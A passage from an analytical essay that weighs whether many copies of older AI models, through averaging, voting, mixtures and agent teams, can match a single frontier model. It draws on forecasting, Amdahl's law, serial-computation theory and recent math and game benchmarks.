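### Averaging forecasts

With probabilities, there is more to combine than a count of votes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, set out an identity that holds for any average of forecasts. If the outcome y is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

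(error of the average)² = average of (each forecast's error)² − average of (each forecast's distance from the mean)².

Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10 on average. Averaging the forecasts gives 0.7, which has a squared error of 0.09. This is the average error of 0.10 minus 0.01, the square of each forecast's distance from 0.7. The squared error of an averaged forecast is never higher than the average squared error of its members, but here it is more than twice that of the better model. An average of weak forecasts can beat a strong one only if the weak ones disagree a lot and err in opposite directions.

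Aitchison and colleagues at Mantic, a forecasting company, tested five models on 113 questions from a 2025 tournament. They tried every way of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. The best mixture used two forecasts from an open-weight model that they had trained further on forecasting, one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and none from Kimi K2.5. Grok 4 was only third best alone, but replacing it lowered the score most, by 1.7 points on a scale where a constant forecast of 50 percent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points each, because their forecasts were similar. The differences are small, and the team reported no margins of error. Still, the importance of the specially trained model suggests that a coalition could deliberately create useful variety by training its copies for different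 kinds of work.

### Pairs of weaker forecasters

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether weaker models can beat a stronger one. They used forecasts collected between July 2024 and June 2026 by ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. They placed 70 forecasters in 16 overlapping groups of 7 to 18, so that all the forecasters in a group had answered the same thousand or more questions. In each group they set aside the strongest forecaster and formed every possible pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in total.

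For each pair, they used half the questions to fit two weights, w₁ and w₂, and combined the probabilities p₁ and p₂ as

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, capped at 1.

They then compared the result with the strongest single forecaster on the other half, using the Brier score. This score is the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better.

| Result on the test questions | Fitted weights | Simple average |
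|---|---|---|
| Groups in which at least one pair matched or beat the strongest | 11 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Pairs that matched or beat the strongest | 315 of 1,121 (28%) | 70 of 1,121 (6%) |
| Pairs within 5 percent of the strongest | 730 of 1,121 (65%) | 345 of 1,121 (31%) |

The figure of 11 out of 16 is the most favourable count, because one winning pair is enough and a group of 18 has 136 pairs. Peng and colleagues identified the winners from the test questions themselves, so some may have won by luck. A coalition that had to choose its pair beforehand couldn't count on picking a winner. The 28 percent is closer to what it could expect from a pair picked at random.

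The fitted weights also gave the pairs an advantage that the strongest forecaster did not get. The weights need not add up to one, so they can correct for probabilities that tend to be too high. In one of the winning pairs, they add up to only 0.68. When Peng and colleagues made a similar correction to single weaker forecasters, the best of these matched the strongest forecaster in 7 of the 16 groups. In a separate analysis of financial questions, one of the best pairs gave its second member a weight of zero, so it was in effect a single forecaster. The owner of the strongest model could correct its forecasts in the same way.

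The results are even less informative about a lag in general capability, because "weaker" here means only a worse score on these questions. In one group, the strongest forecaster was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, and the "weaker" ones included OpenAI's o3 and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pairs beat the leader in all three groups led by this Llama model. They also did so in the group led by GPT-5, where the best pair was Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released the same year as GPT-5. But in the three groups led by Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest models to lead any group, no pair with fitted weights did as well as the leader.

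Pairs of open-weight models matched a closed leader in 3 of the 10 groups where a comparison was possible. The largest gain was a Brier score 9.7 percent lower than Claude 3 Opus's. One model in that pair, Qwen3-235B, came out a year after Claude 3 Opus, the reverse of the order in the running example.

Adding more models did not consistently help. At least one combination matched the strongest forecaster in 11 groups with two members, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five. A coalition with thirteen times as many forecasts as the leader would gain little from most of them.

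### Mixing written answers

Models can also read and improve one another's answers. Junlin Wang and colleagues published a method for this, Mixture-of-Agents, in 2024. Several models answer a question, a second layer of models reads all the answers and writes better ones, and a final model merges the results. The method was tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model picks the better of two answers. Using only open-weight models, it won 65.1 percent of comparisons against a reference model, while GPT-4o, then OpenAI's best model, won 57.5 percent.

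Wenzhe Li and colleagues replied in 2025 that the gain did not come from mixing models. When they gave the last model several answers from the single best model instead, it scored 6.6 points higher on the same test than the mixture did. Variety helped somewhat, but the weaker models' lower-quality answers hurt more. This is a reason for a group of lagging systems to sample its best model repeatedly and add others only if they are about as good.

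Another method combines the models while they generate text. Every model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the program averages these probabilities and draws the next token from the result. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, note that this multiplies the computation by the number of models. They show that choosing one model at random for each token produces the same distribution of text and runs 1.8 to 2.7 times as fast, but they describe the improvement in quality as "relatively modest".

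Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report more positive results in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, with consistent gains over the best single model. They found that multiplying the models' probabilities works better than averaging them. A product favours text that every model rates as plausible, whereas an average can favour text that only one model rates highly. Both methods require the machines to exchange data at every or nearly every token, which is impractical over the slow links between a thousand sites, so a coalition would have to run all the models in one data centre.

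### Whether mixtures will always lead

Trask, who once worked on language models at DeepMind, argues in *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again* that no single system will be the best again. Different models make different mistakes, he says, and a weighted combination cancels many of them out. Any stronger model that a company sells can then be added to the combination. As evidence, he cites combinations of GPT and Claude Opus models that match Anthropic's Fable at a lower price. He also reports that a mixture he tested scored in the low 50s on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and he presents this score as better than that of any model in the mixture.

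Trask's argument is strong when the mixture includes the best model. Well-chosen weights can always give that model most of the influence, so adding others should rarely make the result worse. The panels that did worse than their best member in Kohli's tests gave every model an equal vote. But a coalition of lagging systems does not have the best model, and Trask's examples use the leading companies' own products. One of his combinations is Opus with itself, and Anthropic could do the same with Fable.

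Adding each new model to a combination also requires its owner to sell access. A reader commenting on the post asked what would happen if closed providers prohibited such blending. If the leader kept its best model to itself, it could combine that model with everything on sale, while its rivals could combine only the remaining models. Trask's argument therefore gives good reason to expect that the most capable system in the world will often be a combination, but not that the leader's rivals will own it.

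### Voting on every step

Voting has worked most impressively on a task that breaks into very small steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used voting to get GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, to solve the 20-disc Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that made each move correctly 99.9 percent of the time would fail, on average, after about a thousand moves.

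For each move, the system asked fresh copies of the model for the next move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. It discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because such replies were more often wrong. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins a step with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The chance of completing s steps is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of s. The required lead in votes, k, grows only with the logarithm of s, so a task a thousand times as long needs a slightly larger lead. With a lead of three votes, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

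The table uses the formula to find the smallest lead that gives at least a 95 percent chance of completing the whole puzzle.

| Chance that one vote is right | Lead needed | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 50% or less | No lead is enough | – |

With 13.5 attempts for each one the leader makes, the lagging systems could use this method on steps that their models get right about 90 percent of the time. At lower accuracy, the number of attempts needed rises steeply.

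A high average success rate is not enough, because the vote has to pick the right move at every step. If the models prefer the wrong move at even one of the million steps, adding votes makes failure more likely. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle carries less of this risk than most tasks because all its steps are alike, the position shows everything a player needs to know, and the researchers told the model which strategy to follow. In most long projects, the hard part is finding the strategy and dividing the work into steps, and voting on the steps does not help with that.

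### Crowds against a champion

A few board game matches have pitted one strong player against many weaker ones. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game over the internet against "the World", more than 50,000 people who chose each move by vote. Both sides had about a day per move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but he said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

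Four young players published recommendations to guide the World's votes. One of them, Irina Krush, worked with an online forum where strong amateurs and chess programs examined the main lines in depth. Most voters could follow an analysis that they could not have produced. Late in the game, voters had to choose one move without Krush's recommendation because it did not reach them in time. The World's strength seems to have come mainly from organised search and from voters who recognised good advice, and much less from errors cancelling out as Condorcet described.

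In a similar game in 2025, about 143,000 people on Chess.com held Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in the world, to a draw in 32 moves, again with a day for each vote. They played freestyle chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start and so makes memorised openings useless. A draw counts as a success for the many in one of the senses used here, since they only had to stop the leader from winning. But computers now play chess far better than Carlsen, so even a little hidden help from them would spoil the comparison. The crowd also had time to discuss its moves, which it wouldn't have in a fast game.

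Researchers have tested voting without discussion on programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Takuya Obata and colleagues reported in 2010 that a majority vote among three well-known programs played better than any one of them alone. In the same year Akara, a system that chose its moves by a vote among four programs, beat Ichiyo Shimizu, one of the best women professionals. Conditions were good for voting because the programs were similar in strength and had been developed separately. Neither result shows that several programs voting together could beat one that was a generation ahead of them.

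### Whether diversity beats ability

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known version of the general argument for mixed groups in 2004. In their simulations, problem-solvers search for the highest value on a ring of 2,000 random numbers. Each solver has its own rule for which positions to check next and stops when that rule finds nothing higher. In a group, the next member continues from where the last one got stuck. In one set of runs, groups of ten randomly chosen solvers averaged 94.5 out of a possible 100, while groups of the ten best individual solvers averaged 92.6. The best solvers had similar rules and got stuck in the same places.

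Hong and Page also proved that a large enough group of solvers picked at random from a big enough population will almost certainly do better than an equally large group of the population's best performers. The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes gets stuck, that one solver is the best on average, and that for any solution short of the best, some solver in the population can find an improvement.

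The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem has little content. With a big enough population, the group of best performers consists of copies of one solver, which gets stuck by assumption. The random group never gets stuck, also by assumption, because it is large enough that some member can help at every point. Thompson concluded that the mathematics has no bearing on diversity in real groups. The simulation avoids part of this objection, since its ten best solvers were not identical, but it shows only that a random group can beat the best solvers in some cases.

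The decisive assumption for the lagging systems is that at least one of them can always find an improvement. This nearly held for the fifteen models that answered questions about Colombian law, but it fails on problems that are beyond every lagging system. Hong and Page's solvers also have a perfect verifier, since they can tell immediately whether a new position is higher than the old one. Without one, the fifteen models did worse together than the best of them did alone. The leader also doesn't have to use identical copies of its model. It can vary the model's training and instructions, or add the open-weight models that the lagging group is using.

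## Work that cannot be divided among many agents

Repeated attempts, votes and mixtures all need agents that can work at the same time. Some work doesn't allow this because each step depends on the result of the one before. On such serial work, the lagging side can start thirteen copies for each one the frontier side starts and still finish no sooner.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a kitchen has to make a large stew. The peeling and chopping would take one cook eight hours, and the stew then has to simmer for two. Eight cooks can finish in three hours instead of ten, and eighty cooks in two hours and six minutes. The simmering takes two hours however many cooks there are, so adding cooks can never make the job more than five times faster.

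The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about processors in 1967. If a share s of a job is serial and n workers divide the rest equally, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

As n grows, this factor approaches 1/s.

| Serial share of the job | Speedup with 13.5 workers | Speedup with 1,000 workers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 | 1,000 | None |
| 5% | 8.3 | 19.6 | 20 |
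| 10% | 6.0 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.9 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The table compares a group with a single worker, but the leader has thousands of agents and can divide its work too. Suppose the leader puts 1,000 agents on a job and the lagging systems put 13,500 on it. If a fifth of the job is serial, the lagging systems work only 0.4 percent faster than the leader. If 1 percent is serial, they work 9 percent faster. Even these small gains assume that a lagging agent does every step as quickly and as well as one of the leader's.

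The law matters much less if the lagging systems only have to outproduce the frontier system over time. More systems can work on more tasks at once, even though each task takes as long as before.

### Problems that need a long chain of steps

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that many important problems are serial by nature and that more parallel computing alone will not solve them. In their Sudoku example, a solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on the others. Adding solvers therefore speeds up work on a pile of easy puzzles but not on a single hard one, even if both take the same total work.

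Complexity theory, which studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size, distinguishes parallel problems from inherently serial ones. A computation's width is the number of operations it performs at once, and its depth is the number it must perform one after another. A problem is parallel if it can be solved by a computation whose width grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and whose depth grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of that size. Any other problem is inherently serial. Extra width can often replace depth, but the width then has to grow exponentially, which no coalition could sustain for long.

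Liu and colleagues prove that some problems of choosing a sequence of actions require serial computation. They also prove that diffusion models, which produce an output by removing noise in many rounds, cannot solve inherently serial problems in general if the network has a fixed depth, no matter how many rounds they run. For physics, they rely on older work showing that colliding billiard balls can imitate any computer, so an accurate general method of predicting their motion has to follow the collisions in order. It is still only a hypothesis that mathematical questions are inherently serial. The whole framework also assumes that some problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time are inherently serial, which is widely believed but unproven.

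The theory gives little indication of how often real tasks are inherently serial because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it concerns the worst cases of each problem. Many practical cases may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be good enough. The theory also doesn't favour the leader by itself. An ordinary language model performs a fixed number of serial steps for each token, but it can perform more by writing out a chain of reasoning, and last year's models can do this too. On an inherently serial problem, the number of copies matters very little, and the side whose single copy takes each step faster and more reliably wins.

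In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compare one long chain of reasoning with many short ones. The task is like looking at a map of two separate railway networks and saying which of two stations is connected to a given starting point. They prove that a single chain can always solve the task if its length may grow as a fixed power of the map's size. They also prove that a majority vote among chains of constant length does hardly better than a coin toss, even if the number of chains grows as any fixed power of the map's size. This proof also depends on the unproven assumption that circuits of fixed depth cannot do everything a program with very little memory can.

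Their other proofs replace that assumption with a simplified picture of how a model reasons, in which it looks up the neighbours of one station at a time. If each network is a single line of L stretches, L − 1 look-ups are enough, but a chain with at most (L − 2)/2 look-ups is right exactly half the time. On maps with many junctions, if the chains are somewhat too short, the number needed for a vote to find the answer grows exponentially with the number of junctions. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that this picture has no direct theoretical backing, though their experiments fit it.

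In those experiments, they trained small models on maps made up of d sections with forks and dead ends. A model that had learned to write down only the shortest route had to guess at the forks, and its chance of success was about

1 / (3 × 4ᵈ⁻¹).

With five sections, the chance of success in one attempt is one in 768, so the model would need about 530 attempts for an even chance of succeeding. Each further section would quadruple that number. A model that had learned to explore, turn back at dead ends and write down the whole search solved the maps in one attempt.

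The lagging systems can write long chains of reasoning too, so they would not lose to the leader on these maps. They would lose on tasks that need a longer chain than they can sustain without a fatal mistake, and a short time horizon suggests such a limit. In the running example, the leader's horizon is twelve hours and the lagging systems' horizon is an hour and a half. If a twelve-hour job is one long chain, thirteen agents that each complete the first part have not done the job. They would have to work in relay, with each agent knowing only what the previous one passed on.

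Longer chains of reasoning are not always better, however. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that once a chain was long enough for the task, adding more chains was a better use of compute than adding length. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) reports that when a model answered the same question several times, the shortest chain was the most likely to be right. Compared with choosing a chain at random, choosing the shortest raised the average score on mathematics tests by 2.2 to 15.7 points, depending on the model, while choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points. The two findings are compatible because Mirtaheri and colleagues limited the length of the chains, whereas the models in *Don't Overthink it* decided when to stop, and a model whose reasoning has gone wrong may continue for longer. Both the lagging systems and the frontier system could use this result to choose an answer without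 a verifier, by starting several chains and accepting the first to finish.

### How much a larger research staff adds

A group can share only some of the work in research. Economists often assume that n researchers produce an output proportional to n^λ, where λ is less than 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. If the lagging side has 13.5 times as many AI researchers as the leader, and all are equally good, it produces 13.5^λ times as much output.

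| λ | Output of the many relative to the leader |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 |
| 0.7 | 6.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 |

There is little evidence for any particular value of λ. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland assume a λ of 0.7 when a company grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. In the comments, Greenblatt also uses 0.4, which he says is about the harshest penalty he has heard of and believes comes from studies of software engineering. None of these values comes from measuring research by AI agents.

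If λ falls as the staff grows, the lower values apply, because the leader already has tens of thousands of agents before the comparison starts. Copies of one model may also duplicate more work than people do. One reader of the post suggested that a thousand AI research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over. In reply to a similar worry, Greenblatt said that AI systems might coordinate much better than people, which would raise λ.

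If the leader's agents are better researchers, they could cancel the lagging systems' advantage in numbers. At a λ of 0.4, the leader keeps up if each of its agents is 2.8 times as productive as a lagging one. At 0.7, the figure is 6.2 times. In METR's informal polls at Anthropic, the speedup staff reported doubled from one model to a better one within a few months. Two such doublings in a year would quadruple the speedup, enough for the leader to keep up at 0.4 but not at 0.7. The polls were about people working with AI, so they are only weak evidence of how productive the agents would be by themselves.

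### Slow and fast companies

Greenblatt and Lifland's post is about how much faster AI research would go if AI systems did all of it. They compare three imaginary companies that use the same total compute but differ in the number, speed and quality of their researchers.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
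| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | A normal mixture | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The different working times represent different speeds of thought. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in each calendar year.

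Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar but has a larger increase in staff, so he expects it to speed up progress at least tenfold, and probably about twentyfold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why today's researchers happen to be at the point where more speed and talent stop helping. He imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and who could, for the same reasons, wrongly doubt the value of faster researchers.

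Greenblatt calculates that at a λ of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is worth about as much as having workers who are 5 times as fast. By the same calculation, having 13.5 times as many workers, as in the running example, is worth a 2.8-fold increase in speed. So a leader whose agents were equally good but three times as fast would do slightly more research than all the others combined.

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argued that SlowCorp, with 625,000 chips per researcher, would fail mainly because current methods suit a very different ratio. If researchers had always been this scarce, the field would have automated more of its experiments, and SlowCorp would do better. SlowCorp would therefore be a poor guide to AutomatedCorp, which would have plenty of time to adapt its methods.

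Another objection was that the need to run experiments limits progress more than a shortage of ideas does. Methods that look promising on small models often fail on large ones, so developers have to test them near full scale. One reader doubted that researchers could have discovered reasoning models through any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments close to that size. He also thought a strong version of the objection would imply that most past progress is irrelevant to future systems, although researchers still use several old inventions.

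This objection supports the case for the many. If experiments limit progress, the leader's faster and cleverer researchers spend much of their time waiting for results, while the many have 2.7 times as much compute for running them. If good ideas limit progress, the leader's advantages in quality and speed have their full effect. The thought experiment cannot settle which is true, because it starts from a guess about how badly SlowCorp would do. Greenblatt agrees that actual experiments with different amounts of labour could help answer the question.

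### What teams of agents gain and lose

Experiments with small teams of agents provide firmer evidence, though on shorter tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and test. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their results. In the second, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated with one another. The fourth combined a lead agent with direct messages between the other agents. Each team had the same total budget of reasoning tokens as the single agent.

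| Test | Single agent's score | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. They average −0.3 percent across all tests and kinds of team, but are very large on particular tasks. In the financial test, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a single agent making a wall needed only three steps to look up the recipe, move the stone into place and craft the object. A team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although only the crafting was necessary,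 and spent its budget on messages.

On financial analysis, good organisation could make up for a weaker model. Single agents running Google's models scored 28 percent on average, and single agents running OpenAI's scored 46.5 percent. Teams of Google's models with a lead agent scored 74 percent, but OpenAI's models scored 79 percent in such teams.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent solved more than about 45 percent of the tasks. This would favour lagging systems, which usually have more room to improve than the leader. But the statistical model behind this threshold explains only about 37 percent of the variation in new data, so the threshold is a rough guide.

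The equal budgets make these results too pessimistic for the lagging systems, which can spend much more than the leader on each task. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) compares a single agent with a team that may use more tokens. The team has four agents by default, and both setups use the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A lead agent delegates parts of the task to the others, which work in parallel, and then combines their results. The paper's table also includes the previous flagship, GPT-5.5, which Kaliaperumal describes as eleven weeks older.

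| Test | GPT-5.5, one agent | GPT-5.6 Sol, one agent | GPT-5.6 Sol, four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer work) | 85.6% | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 84.4% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating security flaws) | 45.8% | 71.2% | 74.3% |

On Terminal-Bench, the team added 3.1 points, almost as much as the newer model did. On BrowseComp it added less than a third as much as the newer model, and on SEC-Bench Pro about an eighth. If a team of four had helped GPT-5.5 by as many points as it helped Sol, the older model would have nearly matched a single Sol agent on Terminal-Bench but would still have been 22 points behind on SEC-Bench Pro. A weaker model might gain more than this, since it has more left to solve, but the lagging systems in the running example are a year behind rather than eleven weeks. OpenAI reported these figures itself, and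 it recommends the method specifically for complex tasks that can run in parallel.

### Messages, lost context and spreading errors

Teams lose effort because their members have to communicate. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a single agent needed 7.2 turns of reasoning on average, a team with a lead agent needed 27.7, and the kind of team that combined a lead agent with direct messages needed 44.3. For every 1,000 tokens, teams with a lead agent completed less than a third as many tasks as single agents did. The average number of turns for a team of n agents followed

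2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

so a team twice as large needs roughly three times as many turns. If the many spend 13.5 times a single agent's turns on one task, this formula gives them a team of only about seven. The estimate is rough, because Kim and colleagues fitted the formula mainly to small teams and turns differ in cost. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar limit with a different measure. When agents built applications together, the tokens used per agent were lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger ones.

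A single agent has its whole history available at every step. A team has to compress each member's information into messages, which loses details, and someone has to notice the loss. Single agents overlooked something they had already established in 16 to 25 percent of cases. A lead agent that compared the team's results cut that rate to about 8 percent, while separate agents working without this comparison did no better than single agents.

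Errors spread in a similar way. Kim and colleagues estimated the extra work caused by coordination failures, relative to a single agent, at a factor of 17.2 for teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4 for teams with a lead agent that checked the results. These factors measure wasted work, but teams failed at only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

In teams with a lead agent, a strong model was more useful as a worker than as the leader. A coalition that included the second-best laboratory should therefore give that laboratory's model the hard parts of a task and let weaker models organise the work. But in a small trial of 13 mixed teams, those with a lead agent scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the strong model. Teams that debated gained two points, mostly because of their stronger member.

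Each of these teams had only a few agents, or nine in the largest trials. A coalition could run thousands of such teams on separate tasks and produce more in total, but this wouldn't help with a single task that one small team can't complete.

### What speed is worth to the leader

The leader can also run its model faster. OpenAI already offers faster modes for urgent work, and Liu and colleagues recommend chips that perform each step more quickly, not just more steps at once. But chips work more efficiently when they run many copies of a model slowly, so a leader that wants very fast agents must run fewer of them.

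The operators of the lagging systems can run thirteen times as many copies as the leader, but they can't use those copies to run one chain of reasoning thirteen times as fast. They can buy fast chips too, and last year's model may take less time per step if it is smaller. But if the leader's agents are faster, or reach the same result in fewer steps, the lagging systems will fall behind in any contest where each move depends on the last.

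Suppose each side needs ten hours of serial work at ordinary speed to plan and carry out a move, and the frontier system works five times as fast. It can then move every two hours, making five moves before the lagging systems have answered the first. The lagging systems can divide up the work of preparing answers in advance, but the number of answers needed grows quickly. If the frontier system has three plausible options each time, preparing for two moves ahead takes 9 answers, three takes 27, and five takes 243. At one agent per answer, 13.5 agents are enough for two moves but not three. Preparation also fails if the frontier system does something that none of the lagging systems thought of.

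Amdahl's law also limits how much the leader gains from speed. Faster thinking does not shorten a training run, a laboratory experiment or the delivery of machine parts. If half of a project is such waiting, agents that think five times as fast complete it only 1.7 times as fast, and infinitely fast agents would only halve the time. Speed therefore helps most when almost all of the work is the agents' own computation and the other side has only hours to respond.

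## What a lead in capability is worth outside tests

Being faster or cleverer helps the leader win a contest only if it changes something outside the leader's own computers. In some activities, each improvement in capability adds less than the one before. In others, capability achieves nothing until it crosses a threshold, and combining many systems that fall short doesn't help, just as a thousand nine-metre ladders are no use against a ten-metre wall.

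If extra capability brings diminishing returns, the lagging systems have the advantage, because last year's systems already get most of the benefit and there are more of them. If success requires a threshold level of capability, the frontier system has the advantage until the others reach that level too, which takes about as long as their lag. One failure by a weaker system fits either case, because it doesn't show whether the system's chance of success is small or zero. Only repeated attempts by the weaker system can distinguish the two, and researchers have rarely run them.

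### Open problems in mathematics

The best evidence for thresholds comes from mathematics. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had made ten advances on open problems. Quanta Magazine reported that many mathematicians saw such results as a phase transition, a sudden change like water freezing. But eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* pointed out that OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success and had not disclosed how many, so nobody could calculate a success rate.

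In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) fixed the problems and the budget in advance. Bloom, who runs a catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose the 68 conjectures he considered most difficult and interesting among those open in August 2026. Models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. They had one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as Sol's, so Sol could generate about twice as much text for the same money.

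Further attempts with Astra make it unlikely that its two successes against none were luck, as they easily could have been. Across all its attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved one of the two conjectures six times out of six and the other four times out of four. It solved three others in only some attempts. Another 56 remained unsolved after two to five attempts each, or 172 attempts in total. Astra got the same result every time on 58 of the 61 conjectures it attempted repeatedly. All this cost more than $220,000, about eleven times as much as the original run, and raised the number solved from two to five. Most of the 68 conjectures seem to be beyond Astra too, at least at these budgets.

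Nobody has published a similar series of attempts with the older models. On the two conjectures that Astra always solved, the other four models made eight attempts in total, all of which failed. If all eight had the same chance of success, that chance could still be as high as about 31 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). In the running example, the many have 2.7 times the leader's compute, enough for about three attempts at this budget if prices reflect compute. Three attempts would solve such a conjecture 67 percent of the time if the chance is 31 percent, 14 percent of the time if it is 5 percent, and never if it is zero. The many would do worse than Astra in all three cases, but more compute would help them unless the chance is zero.

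Some of the failures may be due more to the difficulty of writing proofs in Lean than to the mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A large group could share this kind of work, since Lean can check each part separately, but one of its members would first have to find the proof.

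Some evidence suggests that older models can find such proofs once people know which problem to try. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes an observer who noted that Sol and Fable had since proved one of Astra's ten August results, the existence of nonsofic groups, in their ordinary chat interfaces. By then people knew that AI could solve this problem, which saved them from trying hundreds of others. The leader therefore gives away some of its advantage when it announces a success, even if it keeps the method secret.

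The threshold also moved quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. None of the models in Epoch's original comparison was a year old, and Claude Fable 5.1 was about as new as Astra. The test therefore distinguishes one model from its close competitors and gives little direct evidence about a one-year lag, though a year-old model would probably do no better than these four.

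### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something new from little experience, using small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which makes the test, reported that the best model scored 0.5 percent when the test came out in March 2026, and that Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave Astra 62.7 percent under the conditions meant for comparing models, and called it a "step-function change".

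The July score makes the rise look less like a single jump, but the average can rise smoothly even if performance in each game jumps at a threshold. ARC Prize found that the best models, once they worked out how a game functioned, usually played about as efficiently as people. It had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even when they won.

More attempts would not have helped older models much on this test, because the score depends on the number of moves a player needs. In principle, a thousand copies of a model could each explore a separate instance of a game and share what they learned, but their score would fall if all their moves counted. Nobody has reported trying this with older models. Outside the test, this approach would work in a simulation or a laboratory that can repeat an experiment cheaply, but not in a negotiation or an emergency that happens only once,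 because every copy would have to learn from the same few events.

The software around the model also had a large effect on scores. When ARC Prize let Astra keep its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories, its best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent, and its score at the "low" reasoning effort setting rose from 17.5 to 98 percent. The many could write similar software for their own models, so some of the leader's apparent advantage may be fairly easy to copy. The games are also simpler than most real situations, since they have fixed rules and a definite goal.

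### A weakness in encryption

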